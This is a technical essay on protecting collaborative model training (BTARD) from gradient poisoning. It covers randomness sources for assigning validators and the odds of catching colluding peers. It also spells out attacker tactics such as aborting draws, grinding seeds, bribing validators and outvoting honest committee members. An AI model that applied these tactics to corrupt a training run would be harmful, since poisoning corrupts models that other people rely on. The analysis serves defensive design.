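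This gain is small because the opportunity arises in only one round in 14. In a fair draw with two checks, seven cheating attackers lose an average of 0.525 identities per round, or 0.49 if they can abort once. The group can remove nearly all of this advantage by doubling the checks in a redraw, because attackers who abort would then lose about two identities on average. In general, attackers gain by aborting whenever the draw would expose more of them than the one they sacrifice plus those they expect to lose in the redraw.

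A single check can expose two attackers who have falsified an average. When an honest validator finds that a target has broadcast a false inner product, the group also bans the averaging peer that covered it up. Suppose that only these two attackers cheated in the round, and that the group draws the validators after peers broadcast the inner products, as in BTARD's formal algorithm. If the peer that broadcast the false value learns that an honest validator is about to check it, it can abort and accept a ban. Nobody then recomputes the value that would reveal the false average, so the accomplice escapes and the attackers lose one identity instead of two.

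Attackers can also choose which identity to sacrifice. If the draw is about to expose a peer that has been in the run for months, a recent arrival can abort the draw and be banned instead. The number of bans may be the same, but the attackers keep the identity that was harder to obtain. Aborting is therefore more attractive in a group that gives established peers more influence. Counting banned identities is a reliable measure of the attackers' loss only if all identities are equally valuable and equally hard to replace.

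Research on game-theoretic fairness studies this kind of protection, in which a coalition may be able to change the result but has no incentive to do so. Zhang and Wu (2025) note in *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences* that earlier work had established such protection even against majority coalitions, but only where each player prefers exactly one of the possible outcomes. Attackers in BTARD have more complicated preferences, because many pairings suit them equally well and the rest harm them to different degrees, depending on which identities are exposed.

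### Honest peers who fail to reveal

The ban also hits honest peers who lose their connection between committing and revealing, because the other peers cannot distinguish a lost connection from a deliberate abort. The Agora run had 607 departures in 40 days. If a group with that turnover held a draw every 30 seconds, with one second between commitment and reveal, about 20 of the 607 departures would fall between a commitment and its reveal.

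Such losses matter most when the honest majority is narrow. If seven of 16 peers are attackers and two honest peers are lost, attackers make up seven of the remaining 14. This breaks BTARD's assumption that attackers are less than half of the group, and secret sharing could no longer guarantee an unbiased draw either. Attackers can cause such losses by flooding honest peers' connections with traffic. If an honest peer's string has not reached them, they don't know what result they are preventing, so the redraw isn't biased in their favour, but they still remove an honest peer without losing one of their own.

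A milder penalty, such as letting a silent peer return after a few rounds, would protect honest peers but do less to deter deliberate aborts. A group can at least rule out some excuses for silence. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) proposes the Merlin chain, which lets participants credibly commit to being able to recover a random number they claim to have lost in a restart. A peer can then no longer claim that a crash destroyed its string, though it can still claim that its connection failed.

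The peers also have to agree on who was late. BTARD's broadcast channel guarantees delivery but sets no time limit, so an attacker can reveal its string just before the deadline and have it reach some honest peers in time and others too late. Some would then accept the result while others banned the attacker and began a redraw. Peers who read the same channel will agree on whether a string matches its commitment, but they may disagree on whether it arrived in time. Gorbunov and colleagues' argument that a shared channel leads all peers to the same conclusion therefore fails for strings that arrive around the deadline. Before acting on a missing reveal, the peers need a Byzantine agreement protocol, which lets honest participants settle on a common answer even when others lie, and this adds to the waiting time in each draw.

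The channel's guarantee also begins only when an honest peer receives the message. If a peer sends its string only to a few neighbours and all of them are attackers, they can read it, work out the result, and pass the string on only if the result suits them. If they suppress it, the group bans the honest sender and draws again, and the attackers lose nothing. With seven attackers among 16 peers and four neighbours chosen at random, a given honest peer has only attackers as neighbours with probability (7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(15 × 14 × 13 × 12) = 2.6%. In a group this small, peers can avoid this risk by sending their reveals directly to everyone, since each message is only a few dozen bytes.

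## Other sources of unpredictable assignments

A group can take its random numbers from another source instead of running commit-reveal every round. These sources differ in who learns the result first, who can bias it and what doing so requires, what happens when parties go offline, and how long a draw takes.

The simplest source is a single trusted machine. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* gives the example of the NIST Beacon, a service that publishes signed, timestamped random numbers. A single machine can produce the numbers quickly, but anyone who owns it or breaks into it can predict or influence them at no cost. The numbers also stop when the machine goes offline.

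An operator can commit to every draw in advance with a "hash onion", which eth2book's *Part 2*, a guide to the Ethereum blockchain, describes as an early idea for that system. Before the run, the operator picks a secret number, hashes it, hashes the result, and repeats this thousands of times. It publishes only the last hash. At each draw, it reveals the value one layer further in, which anyone can hash to confirm that it gives the previous one. The operator can't influence a draw by substituting another value, but it knows every draw in advance and could tell attackers which rounds are safe to attack.

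### Block hashes

A blockchain is a public record that many computers extend one block at a time. Peers could agree to assign validators using the hash of the first block that appears after the deadline for gradient hashes. In proof-of-work chains such as Bitcoin, computers called miners vary the contents of a block until its hash meets a rare condition, and the miner who succeeds earns a reward. Nobody knows the hash until a miner finds the block.

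The successful miner learns the result first and can discard the block if it dislikes the result. *Building Blocks of Sharding Blockchain Systems* (2021) warns that powerful miners could manipulate draws this way. A miner that discards a block loses the reward for it, and someone else may find the next block. In the example with seven cheating attackers among 16 peers and one check, a fair draw exposes an attacker with probability 0.2625. Suppose the attackers also control a fifth of the mining power and discard every block that would expose one of them. The probability falls to 0.2625 × 0.8/(1 − 0.2625 × 0.2) = 0.22. The gain is modest, and discarding blocks is worthwhile only if the attackers value a saved identity more than a block reward.

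A block hash is a reasonable source of unpredictable assignments only where each valid block takes a lot of work to produce. Where blocks take little work, the producer can reorder the transactions and hash the block again until it gets a result it likes. The producer needs 1.36 tries on average to find a draw that exposes no attacker.

If some miners go offline, the others continue and the draw takes longer. Bitcoin produces a block about every ten minutes, and careful peers would wait for several more blocks because a competing block sometimes replaces the newest one. This delay is long for a run whose steps take half a minute.

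### Ethereum's RANDAO

Ethereum now uses proof of stake, in which people deposit currency for the right to propose blocks. It divides time into 12-second slots, each with one proposer, and groups 32 slots into an epoch. The chain keeps a running random value called the RANDAO. Each proposer signs the number of the current epoch and puts the signature in its block. Everyone verifies the signature, hashes it and combines the hash with the current RANDAO by XOR. Each key has only one valid signature for a given epoch, so the proposer can only publish its block or withhold it. Withholding leaves the RANDAO unchanged. The value at the end of an epoch determines the proposers two epochs later.

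Consecutive proposers who collude have more choice. Suppose an attacker controls the last two slots of an epoch, the value before those slots is 0110, and the attacker's contributions are 1010 and 0011. It can withhold both blocks to get 0110, publish only the first to get 1100, publish only the second to get 0101, or publish both to get 1111. An attacker with the last k slots can choose from 2ᵏ values, but it loses the reward for each block it withholds.

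Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated how many slots an attacker gains by making these choices optimally. An attacker with 5% of the stake can propose 5.048% of blocks, one with 10% can propose 10.19%, and one with 20% can propose 20.68%. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, extended the method to uneven rewards, such as profits that require several blocks in a row. If all blocks pay the same, an attacker with 30% of the stake earns about 5% more than an honest proposer. In a stylized model with a large bonus for five consecutive blocks, it earns 10–11% more. Longer epochs reduce the gain, and heavy enough penalties for missing the last slots of an epoch can remove nearly all of it.

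Some individual opportunities are much larger than the average. *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation* reports that Lido, a large staking pool, could have obtained 16 slots in one epoch instead of 7 by deliberately missing slots two epochs earlier. *Slot a la carte* (Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy, 2025) also considers attackers who push other proposers' blocks out of the chain, and concludes that Ethereum should replace the RANDAO.

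Poisoning a training run is easier than winning extra slots, because most draws in the 16-peer example expose no attacker. As with withheld strings in commit-reveal, a choice between two results usually includes a safe one, and a choice among four almost always does. Attackers with 5% of the stake control the last slot before a draw one time in 20, and the last two slots one time in 400. The list of proposers is public at least one epoch ahead, so attackers can save their false gradients for those rounds. Miners can't plan this way, because nobody knows in advance who will find the next block.

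Attackers don't need to own any stake if they can pay someone who does. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents PayToBias, a program on the blockchain that lets a proposer with k final slots auction its choice among the 2ᵏ possible results. The price of biasing a draw is then the payment needed to persuade one proposer to miss a block.

Peers also have to leave enough time between committing the gradient hashes and the draw. If attackers propose every block in that interval, they know all the possible results before they commit to their gradients. Attackers with 20% of the stake have a 0.2⁵ chance, or about 0.03%, of controlling five given slots in a row, so a one-minute wait makes this unlikely. The wait does not remove the choice that the last proposers have. If a proposer goes offline, its slot passes without a contribution and the chain continues.

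### Threshold signatures

The drand network is a group of servers that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. The servers share a private key that none of them knows in full. drand's *Cryptography* explains that each server picks a random secret and distributes it by verifiable secret sharing, then adds up the pieces it has received to get its share of the private key. Any t servers can then sign a message jointly, but fewer than t can't. The threshold t must be more than half of the servers.

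A draw proceeds as follows.

1. At a set time, each server signs the round number with its own share of the key and broadcasts this partial signature.
2. Anyone who has collected t valid partial signatures combines them into a full signature and checks it against the group's public key.
3. The hash of the full signature is the random number.

In a small example with three servers and t = 2, the private key is 4. The setup has hidden it in the line 4 + 3x, and the servers hold the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 10 and 13. Let M be the round number converted to a point on an elliptic curve, a structure in which it is easy to multiply M by a large number but infeasible to recover that number from the product. The partial signatures are 7M, 10M and 13M. Servers 1 and 2 can combine theirs as 2 × 7M − 10M = 4M, and servers 1 and 3 as (3 × 7M − 13M)/2 = 4M. Every pair arrives at the same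 signature, and nobody learns that the key is 4. (Real keys are far too large to guess.)

A server therefore can't change the result by withholding its partial signature, which removes the last revealer's choice, though it can sometimes delay the result. drand's *Security Model* describes an attacker who takes about half of the servers offline, so that the rest need the attacker's partial signature to reach the threshold. The attacker then learns the number first and decides when to release it. Peers should wait for the round they agreed on, however late it is, because skipping to the next round would let the attacker choose between results again.

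An attacker who controls t servers can calculate all future numbers but can't change them. For gradient checks, predicting them is enough to defeat the scheme. The peers would have no sign that anything was wrong, because the numbers would still pass every test.

If fewer than t servers are online, the draws stop until enough return. Otherwise, drand's quicknet publishes a number every three seconds, according to *We are thrilled to announce the General Availability of our brand new quicknet* (2023). Each round has a fixed clock time, as drand's *Concepts* specifies, so peers can agree in advance to use the first round after their deadline for gradient hashes. Filecoin, an open blockchain network for data storage, already uses drand to elect the participants who produce blocks, according to Filecoin's *DRAND*.

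Peers could also run a threshold scheme themselves. With 16 peers and t = 9, it would withstand seven attackers, and each draw would need one broadcast per peer instead of two. But the peers would have to issue new shares whenever the membership changed, which would be every 45 minutes on average with Agora's turnover. Each time, at least nine of the old members would have to be online and honest. As with secret sharing, nine attackers could predict every draw.

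A group can use commit-reveal and drand together. Bennett and Smolin (2018), in *Trust Enhancement by Multiple Random Beacons*, propose combining several public sources by XOR, which gives an unpredictable result if at least one source is honest. They warn that the protection is weaker if a dishonest source can see the others' numbers before publishing its own. The peers can avoid this problem by revealing their strings before the chosen drand round, so that no peer knows the result when deciding whether to withhold its string. If someone has secretly taken over drand, the last revealer regains its choice, but the draw remains unpredictable as long as one peer is honest.

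### Delay functions

A verifiable delay function (VDF) makes the result of a draw slow to calculate, so nobody can learn it in time to act on it. *RANDGENER* (2023) lists three defining properties. The calculation takes a set amount of time that parallel computing can't shorten much, each input has only one output, and a proof lets others verify the output quickly.

A common construction squares a number T times, each time keeping the remainder after division by N, the product of two large primes. With N = 77, a starting value of 2 and T = 4, the successive values are 4, 16, 25 and 9. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors don't help.

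In Wesolowski's version of the proof, everyone derives a prime number from a hash of the input and output. Suppose the prime is 5. Four squarings raise 2 to the power 2⁴ = 16, and 16 divided by 5 is 3 with remainder 1. The machine that did the squarings publishes 2³ = 8 as its proof. The others confirm that 8⁵ × 2¹ leaves remainder 9 when divided by 77. This check stays short even if T is in the billions. But anyone who knows the factors of N can skip the squarings, so the peers need an N that none of them can factor.

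*Practical and Verifiable Electronic Sortition* (2020) uses a delay function for a lottery. Each entrant submits a string. A server combines all the strings into one hash, applies the delay function to it, and uses the output to select the winners. The calculation takes slightly longer than the registration period, so even someone who has seen all the other strings can't test a string of their own before registration closes.

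In a training run, peers could send random strings along with their gradient hashes, without committing to the strings first. The hashes alone would not be enough, because an attacker can recompute honest peers' gradients and start the calculation early. Peers who go offline contribute no string, and any one working machine can finish the draw. The remaining peers still have to agree on which strings arrived before the deadline.

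The main drawback is the length of the delay, which must outlast the submission period even on the fastest machine an attacker might own. In eth2book's example, a device needs 20 seconds for a calculation that the best possible device finishes in 5, so the submission period would have to be shorter than 5 seconds. If peers on home connections need 10 seconds to submit, the same fourfold difference in speed requires a delay of more than 40 seconds on the slower device, longer than a whole training step in Gorbunov and colleagues' language-model experiment. The peers could run the calculation in the background, but each check would begin at least a round late.

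A delay function can also process a block hash or a RANDAO value, so that a block producer must choose whether to publish its block without yet knowing how the block affects the result. eth2book reports that Ethereum has no active plan to do this and that recent results on how hard such functions are to construct have made adoption less likely.

### Verifiable random functions

The sources above give every peer the same number, so everyone can work out who will check whom. With a verifiable random function (VRF), each peer learns only its own duty. The function takes a private key and a public input and produces a random-looking output with a proof. Only the owner of the key can calculate the output, but anyone with the matching public key can use the proof to verify it. Each key has only one valid output for a given input.

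Suppose 16 peers share a seed. In round 40, peer 5 applies the function to the seed, the round number and the word "validator", and reads the output as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is below 1/16, peer 5 is a validator, and a further hash of the output determines its target from the other 15 peers. Peer 5 recomputes the target's gradient without telling anyone. If it finds a mismatch, it broadcasts an accusation with its output and proof, so the others can verify that it was assigned to check that target.

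Several blockchains select committees this way. *Dandelion* (2021) describes a version that gives more seats to participants who hold more currency. In Algorand, according to *Blockchain Trilemma Solver Algorand has Dilemma over Undecidable Messages* (2019), the seed depends on the previous round, so participants can't work out even their own duties until that round has ended.

The number of validators varies because each peer draws separately. In the example, 36% of rounds have no validator, 38% have one and 26% have more than one. The empty rounds don't help attackers because attackers can't recognize them. With nine honest peers, an honest validator checks a given attacker with probability 1 − (1 − 1/240)⁹ = 3.7% per round, almost the same as in a public draw. If a peer is offline, any check it was due to make is skipped without anyone noticing. Once the peers have a seed, the draw requires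 no messages.

The key must belong to the validator, not the target. In *Biscotti* (2018), a peer-to-peer machine learning system, each peer uses its own key to find the committee that supplies noise to hide its update. This makes sense for privacy, since the peer wants the committee's help. If a gradient-checking scheme did the same, a poisoner would learn who its validator was before anyone else did.

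### Grinding the seed

If the seed depends on something an attacker submits, the attacker can try many submissions and send the one whose seed suits it best, which is called grinding. For example, if the peers skipped the draw and derived the assignment from a hash of all their gradient hashes, the last peer to broadcast could alter the final digits of its false gradient and recalculate the assignment until no honest validator checked an attacker. If one seed determined the assignments for ten rounds, finding a seed that kept the attackers safe in all ten would take about 21 tries. Withholding a string lets one attacker choose between two results, whereas grinding lets it choose among as many as its computer can test before the deadline.

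Ordinary digital signatures may not be suitable for random assignment. *Blockene* (2020), a paper on a blockchain for mobile phones, warns that the common ECDSA signature scheme includes a random number that the signer chooses. An attacker can therefore keep producing new valid signatures for the same message until one gives it a committee seat. With a 1/16 chance of selection, this would take 16 signatures on average. Allowing only one valid contribution per participant, as the RANDAO does, prevents this.

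A newcomer who knows the seed can also grind keys, generating them until one gives a favourable output, so peers should accept only keys registered before the seed was known. Ethereum delays validators' entry and exit partly to prevent them from exploiting advance knowledge of the RANDAO.

Grinding achieves less when each validator draws its assignment privately. Attackers can't calculate honest peers' outputs for any seed, so they can't tell which seed would leave a poisoner unchecked. They can only pick a seed for its effect on their own assignments. This is dangerous when a committee decides by vote, because it helps attackers win a majority of seats, but it matters much less when a single honest validator can expose a false gradient.

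### Public or private assignment

After a public draw, everyone knows who the validator is before it reports its verdict. In BTARD, this period lasts about one round, while the validator recomputes the target's gradient. A poisoner that has drawn an honest validator can use this time to offer it a bribe, threaten it or flood its connection. In the 16-peer example, an attacker draws an honest validator only about once in 27 rounds, so it would rarely need to do this.

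Private assignment keeps attackers from knowing which peers to approach. *A Blockchain-based Platform for Reliable Inference and Training of Large-Scale Models* (2023) selects its committees with VRFs and claims that this makes bribery impossible. That claim is too strong, because a validator can show a briber the same proof of assignment that it shows the group. An attacker could publicly offer to pay any peer that proves it was the validator and stayed silent. PayToBias already automates bribes for block proposers, and a similar program could make these payments. Private assignment protects better against threats and flooding than against bribery, since an honest validator has no reason to identify itself early.

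BTARD would need changes to keep validators hidden, because a validator's missing gradient would show that it was on duty. A hidden validator has to compute its own gradient as well as the one it is checking, either by working longer in that round or by spreading the check over several rounds.

Validators chosen in private can also stay silent without consequences, because nobody else knows they were chosen. They might do so to avoid the work or to protect a poisoner they are colluding with. After a public draw, the group can at least see whose verdict is missing.

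The peers can prevent this by making all duties visible after the checks. Before a deadline, every peer broadcasts a salted hash of its verdict if it was a validator, or of random data if it was not. Everyone then reveals what they hashed, along with their VRF outputs and proofs for the round. The group can now see who had a duty and who failed to report, but nobody can still influence a verdict. This requires two extra broadcasts per peer each round. The group would also have to penalize peers that refuse to reveal, which would again sometimes punish honest peers that had lost their connections.

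### Matching the source to the run

| Setting | Suitable source | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Small closed run with a trusted organizer | The organizer's machine with a hash onion | The organizer knows all draws in advance |
| Small closed run without a trusted organizer | Threshold signatures among the peers | Attackers who reach the threshold can predict every draw |
| Open volunteer run | Commit-reveal combined with a later drand round | Draws stop if too many drand servers are offline |
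| Run with an existing blockchain | The chain's random value, read several blocks after the gradient hashes | The last block producers can withhold blocks or sell their choice |
| Any run whose validators may face threats or flooding | VRFs, with a seed from one of the sources above | Validators can stay silent unless all peers reveal their outputs afterwards |

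## The chance of catching a poisoner when validators collude

Even if nobody can predict or influence the draw, it will sometimes assign an accomplice to check a poisoner, and that check is worthless. When Gorbunov and colleagues tested attacks on BTARD, their malicious validators never accused anyone. Each attacker chosen as a validator therefore lowers the chance of catching the other attackers.

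### The catch probability

BTARD's formal algorithm draws 2m different peers in each round, m as validators and m as targets, and pairs them off. Suppose a particular attacker has just sent a false gradient. All n peers are equally likely to fill the m target places, so the attacker becomes a target with probability m/n. Its validator is then equally likely to be any of the other n − 1 peers, of whom n − b are honest. The probability that an honest validator checks it in that round is therefore

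p = (m/n) × (n − b)/(n − 1).

The other m − 1 pairs make no difference to this attacker. The formula gives 3.75% for 16 peers, seven attackers and one check, as in the earlier example. It gives the following results for 100 peers with ten checks per round.

| Attackers among 100 peers | Chance that a checked attacker's validator colludes | Catch probability p | Average number of attacks up to a ban | Attackers exposed per round if all cheat |
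|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 11 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.071 | 14 | 2.1 |
| 49 | 0.48 | 0.052 | 19 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 99 | 0.9 |

Each additional attacker lowers the catch probability p by about 0.001, however many there already are. The decline is just as gradual when attackers become a majority, with p going from 0.052 with 49 attackers to 0.049 with 51. Even with 90 attackers, the ten honest peers catch each cheating attacker about once in 99 attempts. BTARD needs an honest majority for reasons other than these random checks.

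A large coalition can lose more members per round than a small one, although each member is less likely to be caught. If ten attackers all cheat, the ten checks expose an average of 0.9 of them per round. If 49 cheat, the checks expose an average of 2.5, because a target is more likely to be an attacker.

The formula also has a more general form,

p = q(1 − f),

where q is the chance that someone checks the attacker's gradient in a given round, and f is the chance that the validator colludes if there is a check. In BTARD, q = m/n and f = (b − 1)/(n − 1). The general form also covers draws in which some peers validate more often than others. Suppose ten attackers among 100 peers have built up good reputations, and the group gives trusted peers so many validator slots that an accomplice performs 40% of the checks on attackers. The catch probability is then 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, compared with 0.091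 in a uniform draw. Collusion lowers detection in proportion to the validator slots that attackers hold, whether they hold them through many identities or through a few influential ones.

A peer that approves its target without checking it has the same effect as an accomplice, even if it means no harm, so f should also include lazy validators. To make up for a given f, the group has to multiply its checks by 1/(1 − f), which is twice as many checks if half of the validators are useless and ten times as many if nine out of ten are.

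Gorbunov and colleagues make a small mistake about the catch probability in their convergence proofs. They first estimate it as m(1 − δ)/n, which is slightly too low because it allows a peer to be its own validator. They then state that this estimate is at least m/n, which is false at the first step if there are any attackers, because 1 − δ is then less than 1. For 16 peers with seven attackers and one check, the estimate is 0.035, the claimed minimum is 0.0625, and the correct value is 0.0375. The estimate reaches the claimed minimum only after bans have reduced this group to 12 peers.

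The mistake changes only the constants in the results, so the convergence rates keep the same form. The theorems on BTARD without additional gradient clipping assume that at most a tenth of the peers are attackers, so the corrected bound on the number of attacks is at most about 11% higher.

### How long a poisoner lasts

Each false gradient gets a new draw of validators. If p stays the same, an attacker survives t attacks with probability (1 − p)ᵗ and makes an average of 1/p attacks, including the one that gets it banned.

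In the 16-peer example, with p = 0.0375, that average is 26.7. About half of attackers would be banned within 18 attacks, but one in ten would still be in the run after 60. A group that relies on spot-checks therefore has to tolerate an occasional attacker that lasts several times longer than average.

The figure of 26.7 applies to a single attacker while the other six remain in the run. If the others cheat too, each ban improves the odds of catching each remaining attacker, because it removes a possible colluding validator and leaves fewer peers to check. Suppose all seven attack at every step. With b attackers and nine honest peers left, there are 9 + b peers in total, and the round's single check exposes an attacker with probability 9b/((9 + b)(8 + b)). The average wait for the next ban is 1 divided by this probability.

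| Attackers left | Peers left | Chance that the check exposes an attacker | Average number of steps to the next ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 | 63/240 = 0.263 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 15 | 54/210 = 0.257 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 14 | 45/182 = 0.247 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 13 | 36/156 = 0.231 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 12 | 27/132 = 0.205 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 11 | 18/110 = 0.164 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 9/90 = 0.100 | 10.0 |

The last column adds up to about 37 steps until the group has banned all seven attackers. The standard deviation is about 14 steps, so the calculation is compatible with Gorbunov and colleagues' experiments, in which this usually took less than 150 steps. The last attacker alone accounts for more than a quarter of the time. It no longer has accomplices to protect it, but most checks now go to honest peers. (The calculation ignores the few steps in which an attacker sends no gradient because it is serving as validator.)

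Over those 37 steps, the seven attackers send about 124 false gradients, or 18 each. They could also take turns, with one attacker cheating until its ban while the rest behave honestly. The expected total is the same, because an attacker's chance of being checked by an honest validator does not depend on whether its accomplices are cheating. But the false gradients then affect about 124 steps instead of 37.

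Whether taking turns helps the attackers depends on how much harm one of them can do alone. With clipping, a lone attacker can shift the average only a seventh as far as all seven together, so taking turns makes the attack longer but weaker. In some of BTARD's theorems, honest peers do not know how many attackers are active, and they average without clipping. The attackers are then restrained only by the limit on how far an average may lie from most peers' own slices. One attacker alone can push the average most of the way to that limit, so taking turns does more harm. The proofs of these theorems therefore count the steps in which anyone cheats. With their faulty minimum of m/n, this number would be at most 7 × 16 = 112 in the example, somewhat below the correct 124.

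### Several validators for one target

When two validators check each target, an attacker escapes only if both are accomplices, but the second validator could have checked someone else. Suppose the group can do k recomputations per round, and one honest report is enough to prove that a gradient is false.

If all k validators check the same target, an attacker becomes the target with probability 1/n. At least one validator is honest with probability of about 1 − fᵏ, so the catch probability is (1 − fᵏ)/n. If the validators check k different targets, it is k(1 − f)/n. The two expressions can be compared by factoring the first one:

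1 − fᵏ = (1 − f)(1 + f + f² + … + fᵏ⁻¹).

The second bracket has k terms, none greater than 1, so 1 − fᵏ is at most k(1 − f). Spreading the checks over different targets is therefore always at least as good. 1 − fᵏ is slightly inexact because the draw does not pick the same validator twice, but the conclusion still holds because the chance that at least one of k validators is honest cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances.

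The table compares four ways of using ten recomputations among 100 peers. Each entry is the probability of catching one cheating attacker when validators are drawn without replacement.

| Arrangement | 30 attackers | 49 attackers | 90 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 targets with 1 validator each | 0.071 | 0.052 | 0.0101 |
| 5 targets with 2 validators each | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.0096 |
| 2 targets with 5 validators each | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.0084 |
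| 1 target with 10 validators | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0067 |

With 30 attackers, a second validator for the same target is usually redundant because the first is probably honest. Assigning the second validator to a different target raises the probability of catching a poisoner by more than half. With 90 attackers, the first validator is probably an accomplice, so a second one is nearly as useful on the same target, and spreading validators across targets helps only slightly, though it never lowers the probability of a catch.

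The argument fails if the poisoner can interfere after the draw. If each poisoner can silence one validator, by bribing it or flooding its connection before it reports, checks with one validator per target catch nobody. With two per target, an attacker can be caught only if both are honest. For 30 attackers among 100 peers, the catch probability is then 0.05 × (70 × 69)/(99 × 98) = 0.025. A second validator may therefore be more useful than a second target when a poisoner can find out who its validator is and reach it in time.

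### When validators vote

Spreading also requires that one honest report be enough to get a poisoner banned. If other peers cannot repeat the check or otherwise verify the report, they have to decide whom to believe. If they simply trusted the assigned validator, then with 30 attackers among 100 peers, attackers would run 30% of the checks on honest peers and could have any of those targets banned. The group might instead assign several validators to each target and follow the majority.

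Suppose five validators check an attacker. Of the other 99 peers, 29 are accomplices and 70 are honest. Writing C(a, k) for the number of ways to choose k peers from a, the chance that accomplices hold at least three of the five places is

[C(29, 3) × C(70, 2) + C(29, 4) × C(70, 1) + C(29, 5)] / C(99, 5) = 0.148.

The attacker thus escapes about 15% of the checks on it. If one honest report were enough to prove cheating, the attacker would escape only when all five validators were accomplices, which has a probability of 0.0017. Requiring a majority makes escape almost 90 times as likely. It also uses five recomputations per check. With ten recomputations per round, the group can form two committees of five, and each cheating attacker is caught with probability 0.017. If a single report counted as proof, the group could use ten single validators instead, and the probability would be 0.071.

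Reliability improves slowly as committees grow. If 30 of 100 peers are attackers, the probability that accomplices form a majority of the validators checking an attacker is 0.20 for a committee of three, 0.15 for five and 0.11 for seven. Reducing this risk to about 1% takes 21 validators, all recomputing the same gradient. Adding validators hardly helps when attackers are nearly half of the peers. With 49 attackers, accomplices form a majority 47% of the time in a committee of five and still more than 40% of the time in a committee of 21.

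A colluding majority can also convict an innocent peer. If the target is honest, all 30 attackers are among the other 99 peers, and the chance that they fill most of a five-member committee rises to 0.16. They can do this without sending a false gradient, so checking their own work would reveal nothing wrong. With two committees per round, they can expel an honest peer about every four or five rounds at first. Each expulsion increases their share of the group and makes the next one easier. They would reduce the honest peers from 70 to 30, matching their own number, in about 120 rounds.

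Disagreement within a committee might reveal a problem. *SERENE* (2024) applies this idea for users who cannot do the work themselves and send tasks to several nearby servers. It treats the servers as colluding when they split into two groups that each agree on a different result, then starts a second procedure to isolate the colluders. The framework assumes that colluding servers all return the same wrong results with a fixed probability. Such servers will sometimes lie when outnumbered, which exposes them.

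Attackers in a gradient-checking scheme can be more selective. If they know who is on a committee, they need to lie only when they hold a majority. In a minority, they can vote against their accomplice, who would lose the vote anyway, and appear honest. When they outvote the honest validators, the rest of the group sees a three-to-two split but cannot tell from the votes alone which side is lying.

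Voting can help against scattered cheats or faulty machines, but it lets a coalition convict an honest peer by outnumbering the validators who defend it. Accomplices among BTARD's validators lack this power because one honest report counts as proof, though they can still let a poisoner go.

### Earlier work on volunteer computing

Long before people began training models together, volunteer-computing projects had to choose between duplicating all their work and checking samples. *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (Goodrich, 2009) describes how SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, sent every task to two participants and called in a third if their results differed. The project's director said that half of its resources went to dealing with cheaters, who made up about 1% of users. If that 1% had all colluded, about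 one task in 10,000 would have gone to two of them, who could have returned the same false result unnoticed.

Sarmenta (2001), in *Volunteer Computing*, analysed spot-checking as an alternative that takes less computation. In his model, a central machine called the master gives out independent tasks in batches. It occasionally gives a worker a task whose correct answer it already has. If the worker gets it wrong, the master discards everything the worker has submitted, has other workers redo those tasks and, if possible, blacklists the worker.

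Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, gives an upper limit on the share of accepted results that are wrong. If q is the probability of checking a result, w is the number of tasks per worker in a batch, and δ is the saboteurs' share of the workers, the limit under blacklisting is roughly

(1/(q·w·e)) × δ/(1 − δ), where e ≈ 2.718.

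The limit arises because a saboteur that cheats more often is also more likely to be caught. If it cheats on a share s of its tasks, it avoids detection for the whole batch with probability about e^(−qsw). Its false results count only if it avoids detection, so on average a share s·e^(−qsw) of its tasks become accepted errors. This share is greatest at s = 1/(qw), where it equals 1/(q·w·e). The factor δ/(1 − δ) is the ratio of saboteurs to honest workers.

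Suppose the master checks 10% of results, each worker receives 50 tasks, and a fifth of the workers are saboteurs. A saboteur does best by cheating on 20% of its tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of escaping detection. At most about 1.8% of accepted results are then wrong. Without checks, the saboteurs could make 20% of them wrong.

Sarmenta's master is trustworthy, so f is zero and every check is honest. If the workers check each other instead, q(1 − f) replaces q. In the example, where f is about 0.2, this raises the limit from 1.8% to 2.3%.

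A more fundamental difference is that BTARD's peers never undo an update, so a ban leaves the earlier damage in place. Sarmenta's master can throw out a saboteur's earlier results, which is why a saboteur there benefits from cheating less often. In a long enough BTARD run, an attacker can expect to send 1/p false gradients whether it cheats at every step or every tenth step. BTARD has to rely on clipping to limit the damage that Sarmenta's scheme removes by discarding results.

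Checks are easier to conceal in the peer version. Sarmenta points out that in some search problems the master has few tasks with a known, suitable answer, and clever saboteurs can learn to recognize the ones it reuses. A validator in BTARD repeats an ordinary gradient computation that the target has already committed to, so it needs no prepared answer and the target has no special test to recognize.

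Sarmenta also compared spot-checking with voting, where the master accepts a result once r workers agree on it. If all saboteurs return the same wrong answer, the error rate is roughly (cδ)ʳ, with c between 1.7 and 4. With r = 2, for example, an error requires two saboteurs among the first three workers, which for small δ has a probability of about 3δ², or (1.73δ)². Voting reduces errors sharply when saboteurs are rare, but it at least doubles the work. Sarmenta found spot-checking better when a project can tolerate an error rate of around 1% and more than about 5% of workers are saboteurs. Training with clipped gradients resembles that case, because it can tolerate occasional small errors and the attackers may be numerous.

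For applications that need far fewer errors, Sarmenta combined voting with spot-checking. The master estimates how likely each result is to be correct from the number of workers who agree on it and the number of spot-checks those workers have passed. It repeats the task until the estimate is high enough. When a fifth of the workers were saboteurs, this achieved an error rate of one in a million with about three times the basic amount of work. Sarmenta extrapolated that voting alone would have needed more than 32 times as much.

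A group of peers could keep similar records, but a passed check is weaker evidence when the validator may be an accomplice. Suppose 30 of 100 peers are attackers who cheat at every step. A peer that has passed one check by a randomly chosen peer still has an 11% chance of being an attacker, and after three passes the chance is about 1%. With a trusted master, a single pass would rule out cheating at every step. Neither kind of check is much help in identifying an attacker that cheats only occasionally or has not yet begun.

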